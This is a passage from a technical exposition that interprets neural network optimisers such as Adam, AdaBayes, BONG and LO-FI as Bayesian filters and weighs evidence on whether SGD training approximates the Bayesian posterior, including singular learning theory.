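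There are two natural ways to drop the correlation. One keeps the variances of 0.52. The other keeps the diagonal of the precision matrix, which gives each parameter a variance of 1/11, or about 0.09, the variance it would have if we knew the other parameter exactly. Each gives the closest diagonal Gaussian in Kullback–Leibler divergence, but they differ because the divergence is not symmetric. If p is the exact belief and q the approximation, keeping the variances minimises KL(p‖q), and keeping the precisions minimises KL(q‖p), which is the divergence variational inference usually minimises.

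Suppose a second observation, of the first parameter alone, also has the value 2 and noise variance 0.1. The table compares the three beliefs before and after this second observation.

| Belief | Variance of sum, before | Variance of difference, before | Means, after | Sum of means, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.10 | 2.00 | 1.83 and 0.15 | 1.98 |
| Variances matched | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.83 and 0.95 | 2.78 |
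| Precisions matched | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1.45 and 0.95 | 2.40 |

The exact filter raises the first parameter and lowers the second, which keeps the sum close to 2. Neither diagonal filter changes the second parameter. The filter that matches variances estimates the first parameter correctly, but its estimate of the sum drifts to 2.78 because it has lost most of the evidence about the sum. The filter that matches precisions reduces the variance of the difference from 2 to 0.18 without any evidence, and then moves the first parameter too little.

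Chang, Durán-Martín and colleagues (2023) describe two diagonal extended Kalman filters in *Low-Rank Extended Kalman Filtering for Online Learning of Neural Networks*. One matches variances and is equivalent to a method that Puskorius and Feldkamp proposed in 1991, and the other matches precisions and dates from 2022. Both take time proportional to the number of parameters. Optimisers that accumulate squared gradients are closer to the precision-matching filter, because a squared gradient estimates what an observation adds to the diagonal of the precision matrix.

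### AdaBayes: a filter for a moving optimum

Adam updates each parameter by

θ ← θ − η ⟨g⟩/√⟨g²⟩

where g is the gradient on the current minibatch, η is the learning rate, and the angle brackets denote running averages. RMSprop, an older method, does the same with the current gradient in place of ⟨g⟩. Both resemble a filter, in that parameters with large gradients take smaller steps. But a filter without process noise divides by a precision that grows with the sum of the squared gradients, and Adam divides by the square root of their average.

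Aitchison (2020), in *Bayesian filtering unifies adaptive and non-adaptive neural network optimization methods*, derives the square root from the fact that all the weights move at the same time. To see the effect in the two-parameter example, suppose both parameters start at 0 and only the observation of the sum has arrived. With the second parameter held at 0, the best value of the first is 1.82, and vice versa. If both move to 1.82, their sum is 3.64, far above the observed 2. With the second parameter now at 1.82, the best value of the first is only 0.17.

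In general, suppose the total loss is quadratic with curvature matrix H and its minimum at zero. If the other weights have the values μⱼ, the best value of weight i is

wᵢ* = −(1/Hᵢᵢ) Σⱼ≠ᵢ Hᵢⱼ μⱼ

A filter with the full matrix could calculate how wᵢ* changes as the other weights move. A diagonal filter can't, so Aitchison treats the change as random drift:

w*(t + 1) = (1 − η²/2σ²) w*(t) + noise of variance η²

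The factor in front of w*(t) pulls the optimum slightly towards zero. Without data, this makes the variance settle at σ², which serves as the prior variance, instead of growing forever.

The filter's observations are the gradients themselves. At the current estimate μ, the gradient for one weight has mean H(μ − w*), where H is now that weight's own curvature. Its variance is also H, by the usual identity between the Fisher information and the curvature. One minibatch therefore adds H to the precision. Since H is unknown, AdaBayes, as Aitchison calls the algorithm, uses g² as an estimate of it. If v is the posterior variance after the previous minibatch, each step is

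v_prior = (1 − η²/2σ²)² v + η²

1/v′ = 1/v_prior + g²

μ′ = (1 − η²/2σ²) μ − v′ g

The posterior variance v′ serves as the weight's learning rate. After many steps it stops changing much, and its resting value has a simple formula. Write s for the precision 1/v. For small η, the noise lowers the precision by about η²s² per step, the pull towards zero raises it by about η²s/σ², and the data raise it by ⟨g²⟩ on average. These cancel when

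η²s² − (η²/σ²)s − ⟨g²⟩ = 0

and the positive solution is

1/v = s = (1/2σ²) (1 + √(1 + 4σ⁴⟨g²⟩/η²))

When gradients are small, the inner square root is close to 1 and v is close to σ². Every weight then has nearly the same learning rate, as in stochastic gradient descent (SGD). When gradients are large, the term with ⟨g²⟩ dominates and v approaches η/√⟨g²⟩, the scaling in Adam. Here are some values for σ² = 0.001 and η = 0.001, settings close to those in Aitchison's experiments.

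| Root-mean-square gradient | AdaBayes rate v | SGD rate σ² | Adam rate η/√⟨g²⟩ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00099 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.00062 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.000095 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

The gradients here are of the loss summed over a minibatch, so σ² is the usual SGD learning rate divided by the minibatch size. A learning rate of 0.1 and a minibatch of about 100 give a σ² of about 0.001, which is also roughly the variance of the initial weights in a convolutional layer with 100 input channels and 3 × 3 filters. Aitchison found that AdaBayes's learning rates in a 34-layer image classifier lay close to the formula's curve.

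The pull towards zero also produces weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Developers used to add it to Adam through a penalty in the loss, so Adam divided the penalty's gradient by √⟨g²⟩ along with the rest of the gradient. A later variant, AdamW, shrinks the weights directly, without that division. AdaBayes has the AdamW form because its shrinkage comes from the prediction step rather than from a gradient.

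The algorithm that Aitchison tested differs from the filter in two ways. It replaces the current gradient with Adam's running average of gradients, and it lets the user choose the amount of weight decay. The drift model fixes that amount at η²/2σ², or about 0.0006 for the values in the experiments. Aitchison used 0.00005, less than a tenth as much.

### Where the square root comes from

Earlier derivations of a similar kind gave a different denominator. Ollivier considered a filter with fading memory, which multiplies the old precision by 1 − f before each observation. The precision then follows s′ = (1 − f)s + g² and settles at ⟨g²⟩/f. The learning rate is its inverse, f/⟨g²⟩, so the update divides the gradient by the mean square rather than the root mean square. Variational online Newton, which Khan and colleagues published in 2018, has the same form. Aitchison points out that they then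 added the square root as an extra modification to bring the method closer to RMSprop.

Fading memory is equivalent to adding process noise proportional to the current variance, whereas AdaBayes adds the same variance at every step. Suppose a weight has variance 0.01, so its precision is 100. Adding noise of variance 0.001 lowers the precision by 9. If the variance is 0.005 and the precision 200, the same noise lowers the precision by 33, nearly four times as much, whereas proportional noise would only double the loss. With fixed noise, the precision lost at each step is therefore roughly proportional to the square of the precision. At steady state, the data must replace this loss, so ⟨g²⟩ is also proportional to the square of the precision, and the precision is proportional to the root-mean-square gradient.

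A learning rate of 0.001 in Adam therefore amounts to an assumption that the best value of every weight, given the others, drifts by about 0.001 per step. The weak point of the derivation is the assumption that this drift is the same size for every weight. By the formula for wᵢ*, the drift depends on the weight's curvature and on its correlations with the others. Aitchison's expression for the drift variance leaves out the division by Hᵢᵢ² that the formula requires, and the algorithm then uses one η for all weights. If each weight's drift were proportional to its posterior standard deviation, the update would again divide by the mean squared gradient instead of its square root.

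One reasonable defence of fixed noise is that, under Adam, the size of a weight's steps depends mainly on η and very little on the weight's curvature, so the optima of different weights could plausibly drift at similar speeds. But this defence assumes that the optimiser already behaves like Adam. Fixed noise also has the drawback that, unlike proportional noise, it depends on the units of each parameter.

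Khan and Rue (2021), in *The Bayesian Learning Rule*, explain the square root in Adam's update more modestly, as a correction for the scale of minibatch gradients. Multiplying the loss by a positive constant scales g and √⟨g²⟩ by the same factor, so Adam's step stays the same. Corrales and Ríos Insua (2026), in *A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation*, explicitly treat process noise as a design choice for models that keep adapting to unlabelled data after training. Their options include proportional noise, equal noise in every direction, and a version that discards all earlier curvature. They leave the size of the noise as a setting because unlabelled data alone can't determine it.

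### Results on CIFAR

Aitchison's 2020 experiments trained a 34-layer ResNet and a 121-layer DenseNet, two standard designs for image recognition, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The AdaBayes-FP variant sets the learning rate directly to the resting value. The table gives the lowest test error that each optimiser reached, in per cent.

| Optimiser | CIFAR-10, ResNet | CIFAR-10, DenseNet | CIFAR-100, ResNet | CIFAR-100, DenseNet |
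|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 5.17 | 5.58 | 22.71 | 21.29 |
| Adam | 7.11 | 6.69 | 27.59 | 26.64 |
| AdamW | 5.08 | 5.19 | 24.85 | 23.48 |
| AMSBound | 4.94 | 4.96 | 23.00 | 22.36 |
| AdaBayes-FP | 5.23 | 4.91 | 23.12 | 22.60 |
| AdaBayes | 4.84 | 4.56 | 22.92 | 22.09 |

AdaBayes beat Adam by 2 to 5 percentage points, and AdamW by up to 2. Its lead over AMSBound, another hybrid of SGD and Adam, was at most 0.4 points. Plain SGD had the lowest error on CIFAR-100. SGD's advantage was larger in test loss, at 0.83 and 0.77 for the two networks, against 0.94 and 0.93 for AdaBayes-FP, the better of the two AdaBayes variants. Aitchison concluded only that the new methods were comparable to the best adaptive optimisers and that SGD often did better than all of them.

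These figures provide little evidence about Bayesian filtering. The networks trained on the same images for more than 200 epochs, which a filter would treat as more than 200 separate datasets. Picking the lowest test error during training also makes every method look somewhat better than it is. Most importantly, the error rate depends only on the means, and Aitchison did not compare the variances with those of a posterior.

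### The Bayesian learning rule

Khan and Rue reach many of the same optimisers without a stream of data. They take the total loss L(θ) on a fixed dataset, including any penalty on the parameters, and look for the belief q that minimises

E_q[L(θ)] − entropy of q

The entropy measures how spread out q is, so the second term stops the belief from collapsing onto a single point. If L is the negative log of the prior times the likelihood and q can be any distribution, the solution is the full posterior. If q must be Gaussian, it is the variational approximation. The Bayesian learning rule searches for it with natural gradient steps on the parameters of the belief. For a Gaussian with mean m and precision matrix S, one step with learning rate ρ is

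S′ = (1 − ρ)S + ρ E_q[∇²L(θ)]

m′ = m − ρ S′⁻¹ E_q[∇L(θ)]

Simplifying these two lines gives familiar algorithms. Fixing S at the identity matrix and replacing the average gradient with the gradient at the mean gives gradient descent. Keeping the full matrix, evaluating both derivatives at the mean and setting ρ = 1 gives Newton's method. Using a diagonal S with curvature from minibatches gives variational online Newton. Replacing that curvature with the squared gradient and putting a square root in the denominator gives RMSprop. Adam also needs momentum, a running average of past gradients.

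The rule scales each minibatch's curvature up to the size of the whole dataset, so S is a running estimate of one fixed total. The factor 1 − ρ gives old minibatches less weight in this estimate, but the final belief still reflects all the data, and repeated passes don't count anything twice. AdaBayes instead treats its data as a stream of observations of a moving target. The same optimiser can therefore be derived from two different Bayesian problems, whose posteriors need not have the same variances.

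Khan and Rue do not claim that deriving these algorithms from the rule explains why they work well. They also identify two gaps between the optimisers and a usable posterior. The first is that gradient descent corresponds to a covariance that the user fixed in advance, so running it does not estimate that covariance.

The second gap arises when an optimiser squares the average gradient of a minibatch rather than each example's gradient. Suppose the gradients of individual examples for some weight have mean zero and mean square 1. The average over a minibatch of 100 examples then has variance 1/100, so the optimiser records about 0.01 where the curvature is about 1 per example. A posterior variance computed from that number would be a hundred times too large. The constant factor hardly affects optimisation, because the learning rate can be adjusted to compensate. Khan and Rue recommend squaring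 each example's gradient separately before summing, which takes slightly more computation. They cite experiments by Osawa and colleagues in which one such method, which also averages over draws from the belief, matched Adam's performance and gave better uncertainty estimates.

### One step per observation

Bayesian online natural gradient, or BONG, applies the same idea to a stream. With the latest belief as the prior, the variational objective for a new observation is

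−E_q[ln p(y | θ)] + KL(q‖prior)

The Bayesian learning rule would take repeated steps on this objective until q stops changing. Jones and colleagues instead take one natural gradient step with learning rate 1 and leave out the divergence. Omitting it doesn't change that step, because q starts equal to the prior, where the divergence is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is zero. Stopping after one step keeps q near the prior without a penalty.

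For conjugate models, that one step gives the exact posterior. A second step would have to include the divergence, because q would no longer equal the prior. Without the divergence, the algorithm would count the observation twice.

Jones and colleagues also discuss a method by Bencomo and colleagues (2023) that doesn't use a covariance. Their implicit filter starts from the previous estimate and takes gradient steps on the new observation, stopping early. The choice of optimiser and the number of steps serve as the prior. This version of the filtering view needs the least computation, and it doesn't estimate the variances.

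BONG itself works with several kinds of Gaussian. Between the diagonal and the full matrix lies a precision matrix of the form

P⁻¹ = D + WWᵀ

where D is diagonal and W has a small number of columns, the rank. Each column stores one direction in parameter space about which the data are informative. In the two-parameter example, the exact precision matrix is the identity plus 10 times the all-ones matrix. A single column with two entries of √10 represents it without error.

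Jones and colleagues compared these families on only the first 2,000 images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using a convolutional network with 57,722 parameters. With 10 outputs, the three families have roughly the following computational requirements. The last column compares only the leading terms of the operation counts.

| Precision matrix | Numbers stored | Relative work per image |
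|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 58 thousand | 1 |
| Diagonal plus rank 10 | 635 thousand | 4 |
| Full | 3.3 billion | 5,800 |

The rank-10 belief gave better predictions than the diagonal one, and rank 1 did about as well as the diagonal. Jones and colleagues add, without showing the results, that ranks of 5 to 10 often did as well as the full matrix. On robot-arm data, with a network of 881 parameters, rank 10 also gave results similar to the full matrix. A few directions seem to capture most of the useful correlations in these small networks, at least early in training.

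In the same experiments, BONG did better than both a version with ordinary gradients and the Bayesian learning rule. With the best approximation of the curvature, though, its lead over the Bayesian learning rule was small, and the main difference was speed. BONG needs no learning rate, while the researchers tuned the other methods' learning rates on held-out data. It still needs a prior variance, which they also tuned.

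### Low-rank filters and other recent methods

Chang and colleagues introduced the low-rank approach in 2023 as a filter called LO-FI. Each observation would add one column to W for every output of the network, so the filter has to compress W after each update. It uses a singular value decomposition to keep the directions that contribute most, and adds the diagonal part of the rest to D. This leaves the diagonal of the precision matrix unchanged. With no columns in W, the method reduces to the diagonal filter that matches precisions.

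They tested LO-FI on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with a network of 648,010 parameters. At rank 10, LO-FI needed the fewest examples to reach a given accuracy, averaged over 100 trials. SGD with a store of the 10 most recent examples came next, then Adam with the same store. The diagonal Kalman filters and plain online gradient descent learned the slowest. In tests of ranks from 1 to 50, raising the rank helped up to about 10, and then the gains levelled off. On a much smaller regression problem, where the full extended Kalman filter was practical to run, it learned faster than LO-FI.

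This is a fairly direct test of the diagonal assumption, because the filters differ mainly in how they store the precision. The diagonal filters used the Kalman formulas and a prior, yet they learned no faster than methods without variances. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a diagonal belief is good enough if the network is deep. Chang and colleagues mention this argument but report that it did not match their experience, though their networks had only a few layers.

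In a 2025 thesis, Duran-Martin presents LO-FI alongside two other ways to save memory. One runs the filter in a low-dimensional subspace of the parameters, chosen during a warm-up phase. The other uses such a subspace for the earlier layers and keeps a separate belief about the last layer. Both reduce the number of quantities the filter tracks, whereas LO-FI tracks every parameter and compresses the matrix.

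*Full-Covariance Smoothing of Bayesian Neural Networks for Online Adaptation* (Wright, Jing and colleagues, 2026) treats the layers of a network as successive time steps. A forward pass carries a mean and covariance from layer to layer, and once the target is known, a backward pass revises the belief about each layer's weights. The method keeps correlations within each layer, which earlier methods of this type dropped, but it assumes the weights are independent of the layer's inputs.

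The networks had two hidden layers with 7, 20 or 50 units each, so even the largest had only a few thousand parameters. In a simulated task with a robot arm whose controls rotated every 60 samples, the method reached an average success rate of 80 per cent. Two diagonal methods reached about 63 per cent, and a network trained with AdamW on stored examples reached 49 per cent. The large model that drove the robot stayed fixed, and the filter trained only a small network that corrected its output. Making every layer ten times wider would multiply the computation in the main step by 100,000, so Wright and colleagues suggest low-rank versions for larger networks.

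Corrales and Ríos Insua also apply BONG, replacing the likelihood with a loss on unlabelled data. Several of their demonstrations use logistic regression on two-dimensional points with polynomial features, which has at most a few dozen parameters. They also discuss adapting only a small part of a larger network, such as its last layer or its normalisation parameters. This is the usual compromise in their field, and it would make a richer covariance computationally feasible.

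### Whether the variances are right

An optimiser's resemblance to a filter is weak evidence about the variances, because a suitable choice of process noise can produce almost any learning rate. Take one parameter with curvature H per observation and a constant learning rate a, smaller than 1/H. A filter whose process noise has variance a²H/(1 − aH) settles at a posterior variance of a. The optimiser therefore matches this filter whether or not anything in the problem drifts by that amount. Corrales and Ríos Insua equate a fixed learning rate with equal noise in every direction, but by this formula that holds only if the curvature is also equal in every direction.

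The variance in AdaBayes describes uncertainty about the best value of one weight given the current values of the others. It stops shrinking once the process noise adds as much variance as the data remove. With the settings in the earlier table and a root-mean-square gradient of 1, it is about 0.0006 after both a thousand and a million minibatches. A diagonal filter without process noise would have a variance of about 0.000001 after a million. The AdaBayes variance could be correct for the moving optimum but wrong by a factor of 600 for the full posterior of a fixed weight.

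Tests of predictions are more informative. If a belief about the weights is good, averaging the predictions of networks drawn from it should work at least as well as using the mean weights. On MNIST, Jones and colleagues found that predicting with sampled weights was generally much worse than predicting with the mean. Chang and colleagues report the same problem. Passing the samples through the network's linear approximation at the mean removed most of the problem, which makes sense because the filter computed its covariance for that approximation. The variances are therefore usable with the linearised network, but they are too large to describe the range of weights over which the real network performs well.

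With the linearised network, the rank-10 version of BONG was the best calibrated of the methods that Jones and colleagues compared, meaning its stated probabilities came closest to the observed frequencies. This is good evidence for its predictions after 250 to 2,000 images, but it doesn't settle whether the variances of individual weights are right, because errors in different directions can cancel in a prediction.

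A method's accuracy doesn't show how good its uncertainty estimates are either. When Wright and colleagues trained networks to predict the motion of a simulated cart and pole, their full-covariance method had an average error of 0.082, against 0.117 for one of the diagonal methods. But the diagonal method had the better log-likelihood, a score that also penalises wrong variances. On a second, noisier simulation, the full-covariance method was better on both measures.

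## Whether the full posterior describes networks trained by gradient descent

An optimiser can use a filter's formulas and still keep variances far from those of the full posterior. Training might nevertheless agree loosely with Bayes' rule, by ending mostly in the regions of parameter space where the full posterior puts the most probability, even if the optimiser never computes that probability. Researchers disagree about whether training does this.

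One view is that training is rough sampling, so a trained network is approximately a random draw from the posterior, and the probability of a region predicts how often training runs end there. This would be convenient, because mathematicians know a lot about the posterior with large datasets, and none of it depends on the optimiser. The opposing view is that the path of training determines the result. Gradient descent starts from particular initial weights, follows the slope and stops at a good solution it reaches. The posterior describes where an ideal sampler would be after unlimited time, which no training run has.

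People who hold the sampling view often also claim that large-data formulas describe the posterior at realistic dataset sizes. The posterior could describe trained networks well even if those formulas were inaccurate at those sizes.

### The posterior with a large amount of data

For regular models, the main large-data result is the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. Suppose the data come from the model with a true parameter θ₀, no other parameter gives the same distribution, the Fisher matrix J is invertible at θ₀, and the prior is continuous and positive there. Under mild further conditions, the posterior after n observations approaches the Gaussian

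N(θ̂, J(θ₀)⁻¹/n)

where θ̂ is the maximum likelihood estimate. The prior has no effect in the limit. In the earlier example of estimating a mean, the posterior variance is 1/(n + 1) and the theorem gives 1/n. The theorem concerns the exact posterior, and belief states that an algorithm updates approximately need separate sequential versions.

Neural networks are singular, so the theorem doesn't apply. If all the outgoing weights of a hidden unit are zero, for example, its incoming weights can take any values without changing the output. The best parameters then form a curve or surface instead of a point, and J is not invertible on it. Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for such models. Its central quantity is the free energy,

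Fₙ = −ln ∫ p(y₁ | θ) ⋯ p(yₙ | θ) p(θ) dθ

which is low if the model and prior together predicted the data well. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, derives its behaviour in the regular case:

Fₙ = nSₙ + (d/2) ln n + a bounded remainder

Sₙ is the average negative log-probability that the true distribution gives to the data, and d is the number of parameters. The second term is the extra loss from not knowing θ₀ in advance. The posterior shrinks to a region about 1/√n wide in each of d directions. The prior gives that region a probability of order n^(−d/2), whose negative logarithm is (d/2) ln n.

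In a singular model, many more parameters are nearly optimal. Let V(ε) be the prior probability of all parameters whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution is at most ε. For small ε it behaves like

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (ln 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and m, a whole number, is its multiplicity. Watanabe's theorem puts them into the free energy:

Fₙ = nSₙ + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + a bounded remainder

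In a regular model, λ is d/2 and m is 1, while in a singular one λ is usually smaller. For example, if two parameters a and b give a divergence of a²b², λ is 1/2 instead of 1. To leading order, a Bayesian's expected loss on new data exceeds the loss from predicting with the true distribution by λ/n. The theorem assumes that the model can represent the true distribution exactly and that the divergence is an analytic function of the parameters.

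The expansion also applies to separate regions of parameter space, each with its own coefficient, and predicts which region has more posterior probability. Suppose region A has λ = 10 and a loss 0.01 per observation above the optimum, while region B has λ = 50 and no excess loss. Ignoring the smaller terms, A has the lower free energy while 0.01n is less than 40 ln n, or up to about 43,000 observations. By 50,000, B is more probable by a factor of about e⁶⁷. The posterior therefore switches abruptly from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones as data accumulate. If two regions fit equally well, the probability of the one with the smaller λ, relative to the other, grows in proportion to n raised to the difference in λ.

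### One-step losses add up to the free energy

The free energy is also the total loss of a Bayesian who predicts each observation before seeing it. Write Zₙ for the integral in the definition, so that Fₙ = −ln Zₙ and Z₀ = 1. The Bayesian's probability for the next observation averages the model's predictions over the current posterior:

p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁) = Zₙ/Zₙ₋₁

Taking minus the logarithm gives a one-step loss of Fₙ − Fₙ₋₁. Adding up these losses from step 1 to n cancels the intermediate terms and leaves Fₙ − F₀ = Fₙ. This identity is exact for any model and any n.

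In the example with observations 2, 1 and 3, the Bayesian predicts each observation in advance with a Gaussian whose mean is the current posterior mean and whose variance is the posterior variance plus the noise variance of 1.

| Order | Observation | Predicted mean | Predicted variance | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2.266 |
| Forward | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.122 |
| Forward | 3 | 1 | 1.33 | 2.563 |
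| Reverse | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3.516 |
| Reverse | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.205 |
| Reverse | 2 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.229 |

Both orders give a total of 5.95, which is also the free energy computed directly from the joint distribution of the three numbers.

The identity suggests a test of the sampling view. In single-pass training, the loss on each new batch, measured before the update, is a one-step prediction loss. If the network predicted like a Bayesian, its excess loss would fall as λ/n for large n. The running total of that excess would then grow as λ ln n, so plotting it against ln n would give a straight line with slope λ.

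The slope of such a plot depends on how predictions are made. A Bayesian averages predictions over the posterior, whereas a network has one parameter vector. In the example of the mean, predicting from the posterior mean has an expected excess loss of about 1/(2n), the same as the Bayesian average to leading order, while predicting from a random posterior draw has about 1/n. A network that resembled a posterior draw would therefore give a line twice as steep as the Bayesian average in this model. In a singular model, the ratio of the two slopes also depends on a quantity other than λ. A straight line would not establish the sampling view, since the online natural gradient can reach the same 1/n rate in regular models without sampling.

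A curved line would be more informative. Under the λ/n law, ten times as much data cuts the excess loss by a factor of ten. The loss of large language models typically falls much more slowly. Bayesian inference with the same network might improve just as slowly if the law only holds with more data than is available. So the slow curves are evidence against using a single λ over the measured range, but they don't show whether the network resembles the posterior.

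### Constant-rate training on a fixed dataset

*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) describes the best-known mechanism for the sampling view. With a constant learning rate, minibatch noise keeps SGD from settling at one point. After a long time, its position follows a stationary distribution, which Mandt, Hoffman and Blei propose using as an approximate posterior. For this to work, according to *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026), the noise must be Gaussian, with the same variance in every direction and at every point, and the minimum must not be degenerate.

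A calculation in one direction shows why the noise matters so much. Put the minimum at zero, and let H be the curvature of the average loss and c the variance of the minibatch gradient. Each step multiplies the position by 1 − ηH and adds noise of variance η²c. The variance v of the position stops changing when v = (1 − ηH)²v + η²c, so

v = ηc/(H(2 − ηH)) ≈ ηc/(2H)

The posterior variance given n observations is about 1/(nH). If c is the same in all directions, v is the same multiple of the posterior variance in every direction, so the stationary distribution is a tempered posterior, in which the likelihood is raised to some power. With η = 2/(nc), the power is 1 and SGD samples from the posterior.

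The variance of minibatch noise, by contrast, depends on the curvature. When the model can represent the true distribution, the gradient for one observation has variance H at the optimum, because Fisher information equals curvature there. The average gradient over a minibatch of b observations then has variance c = H/b, so v is about η/(2b) whatever the curvature. This table uses n = 10,000, b = 10 and η = 0.002.

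| Curvature H | Posterior variance | Stationary variance of SGD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.000001 | 0.00011 |

The learning rate that is right for the first direction gives a variance about 110 times too large in the second, so no single rate works for both. Multiplying the gradient by J⁻¹ would change the variance to η/(2bH), which matches the posterior in both directions if η = 2b/n. A filter needs the same scaling to follow the posterior over time.

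The posterior describes SGD even less well in flat directions, where H is zero. The posterior is as wide there as the prior allows. But if H is zero because the direction has no effect on the predictions, the gradient noise is also zero, and SGD doesn't move along that direction. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) concludes more generally that noise which varies with position and direction need not produce an equilibrium distribution of this kind.

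### How often training finds each function

Even if the distribution over weights is wrong, training could still find each function about as often as the posterior predicts. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) tested this on two-class tasks in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. They defined a function by the labels a network gives to a fixed set of test items, so 100 items allow about 10³⁰ possible functions. For each setting, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks from random starting weights, stopped each one at the first epoch without training errors, and counted how often each function appeared.

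The comparison used the posterior that results from drawing random initial weights and keeping only the networks that fit every training example. Drawing enough networks directly is impossible, so this posterior was approximated with Gaussian processes, which describe very wide networks. The probability that training found a given function was similar to that function's posterior probability for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, on data that included handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and film reviews. This was also true for Adam, RMSprop and other variants of SGD. The posterior probabilities of functions that fit the training data varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and training found functions from the small group with the highest probabilities. Changing the optimiser or batch size produced smaller but measurable differences.

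This is the strongest evidence that the posterior predicts the outcome of training, but it doesn't support the stationary-distribution mechanism. Training stopped as soon as the networks fitted the data, so they had no time to settle into a stationary distribution. Mingard and colleagues attribute the agreement to the map from parameters to functions. Some functions occupy a far larger share of parameter space than others, so random draws and gradient descent both tend to find them. A supporter of the path view could accept this explanation and add that the path influences which function training finds among those with similar shares.

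The evidence is also weaker for networks of ordinary width, because the Gaussian process is exact only for infinitely wide ones. Mingard and colleagues note that Wenzel and colleagues found larger differences when they sampled the posteriors of finite networks. The comparison can also cover only functions common enough to appear in the samples. The results don't test the λ ln n term, because this posterior is just the prior restricted to functions without training errors.

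### A tempered posterior within one region

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026), in *Almost Bayesian*, connect SGD to singular learning theory more directly. They model the late stage of training as diffusion through a porous material, in which degenerate regions of the loss act as the pores. If a steady state exists, and if the diffusion rate D is roughly constant within a region, the distribution of the weights there is

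p(θ) ∝ exp(−L(θ)/D)

where L is the average loss on the n training examples. (This sets one scale factor, the friction, to 1.) Since the likelihood of the whole dataset is exp(−nL), this is the likelihood raised to the power 1/(nD). D depends on the local learning coefficient, on how quickly training spreads through the region, and on a length scale that the user chooses.

To test this, Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained many identical small networks on points from two interlocking crescents. They grouped the solutions into clusters and compared how often SGD ended in each cluster with the frequencies from a Langevin sampler, which adds Gaussian noise to each gradient step to approximate the posterior. Before any correction, SGD favoured one cluster more than the sampler did. After they corrected for tempering, the two distributions were almost identical, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence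 of 0.009. However, they chose the length scale by checking how well the theoretical distribution fitted the SGD runs, which makes the close match less impressive. The uncorrected result is mild evidence against the simple claim that SGD samples the posterior.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker also measured how the distance travelled by the weights grows with training time. In ordinary diffusion, doubling the time multiplies the distance by about 1.41. For a language model with a million parameters, the fitted exponent of 0.33 gives a factor of 1.26. For an 18-layer image classifier late in training, the exponent is 0.004 and the factor is 1.003. Weights that move so slowly can explore only a tiny neighbourhood, so the theory has to be restricted to one region, and something else has to explain how training reached it. Hennick and De Baerdemacker also say that their theory does not yet cover Adam,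 and that SGD might settle into a state with permanent currents through parameter space instead of an equilibrium.

### A predicted transition with 300 examples

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, tested a prediction about which of two solutions a network learns. They studied a single layer of attention, the mechanism by which a language model combines information from different positions in a text. At each position, the layer has to output the token from the position before. It can spread its attention evenly over the sequence, or it can attend only to the preceding token, which solves the task. They derived the posterior over attention patterns and reduced it to a few numbers that measure the strength of these two patterns.

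For standard softmax attention, the theory predicts that the most probable pattern switches abruptly from even attention to copying at about 300 training examples, where the two patterns are equally deep minima of the negative log posterior. Lavie and colleagues confirmed the transition by sampling the posterior and by training with Adam. For a simplified linear form of attention, the theory predicts an early continuous transition and then a gradual change to copying.

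Here the posterior correctly predicted what an ordinary optimiser would learn, in a setting where the network's internal features change. But each point on the curve is a separate network trained on a dataset of a different size, so the result doesn't show that a single run working through a stream would switch after the same number of examples. Lavie and colleagues also note that the training trajectories don't follow the slope of the negative log posterior over patterns, because the optimiser moves in the space of weights.

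### Treating a checkpoint as a local posterior

Much recent work applies the theory to one trained network at a time. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, describe the usual procedure. It takes a checkpoint θ* (the saved weights at some stage of training) and samples from

p(θ) ∝ exp(−nβL(θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θ*‖²)

The second term is a Gaussian prior centred on the checkpoint, which keeps the samples nearby, and β tempers the likelihood. With β = 1/ln n, the average of nL over the samples exceeds its minimum by about λ ln n, so dividing this excess by ln n gives an estimate of the local learning coefficient λ. In a regular model with a weak prior, each parameter contributes 1/(2β) = (1/2) ln n to the excess, so the estimate is d/2, which is the correct value for such a model. Levine reports that these estimates jump at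 particular moments in training, and that researchers interpret the jumps as the formation of new internal structure.

Hitchcock and colleagues used local posteriors to predict which data would help a network learn. They trained a transformer with 15 million parameters on 16 × 16 grids in which some sites are occupied and a connected path of occupied sites runs from bottom to top. They inferred from how the loss varied across samples from these posteriors that sparsely occupied grids would make the rule about the path easier to learn. They then retrained the model on data weighted towards either sparse or dense grids, and it learned the rule faster when the data was weighted towards sparse grids.

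This success shows that the shape of the loss around a checkpoint is informative. It is little evidence of why training arrived there, because the prior is centred on the checkpoint by construction. A network that reached θ* by any other route would have the same local posterior.

### What could draw training towards the posterior's regions

Critics object that nobody has shown a mechanism by which SGD would move towards the degenerate points where, according to singular learning theory, the posterior concentrates. It concentrates there because a large volume of nearly optimal parameters surrounds them. A gradient step depends on the slope at the current point and does not measure that volume. SGD can easily run into a broad valley, but the theory more specifically predicts that probability concentrates where the set of optimal parameters is most singular, for instance where several valleys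 cross.

Levine says the theory is exact for Bayesian learning and calls its link to gradient descent an open problem. To argue that gradient descent is close to Bayesian learning, Levine cites Khan and Rue, who derive SGD from a single Bayesian learning rule. But they get SGD only by fixing the covariance in advance, so their derivation can't show that SGD weighs regions by their volume.

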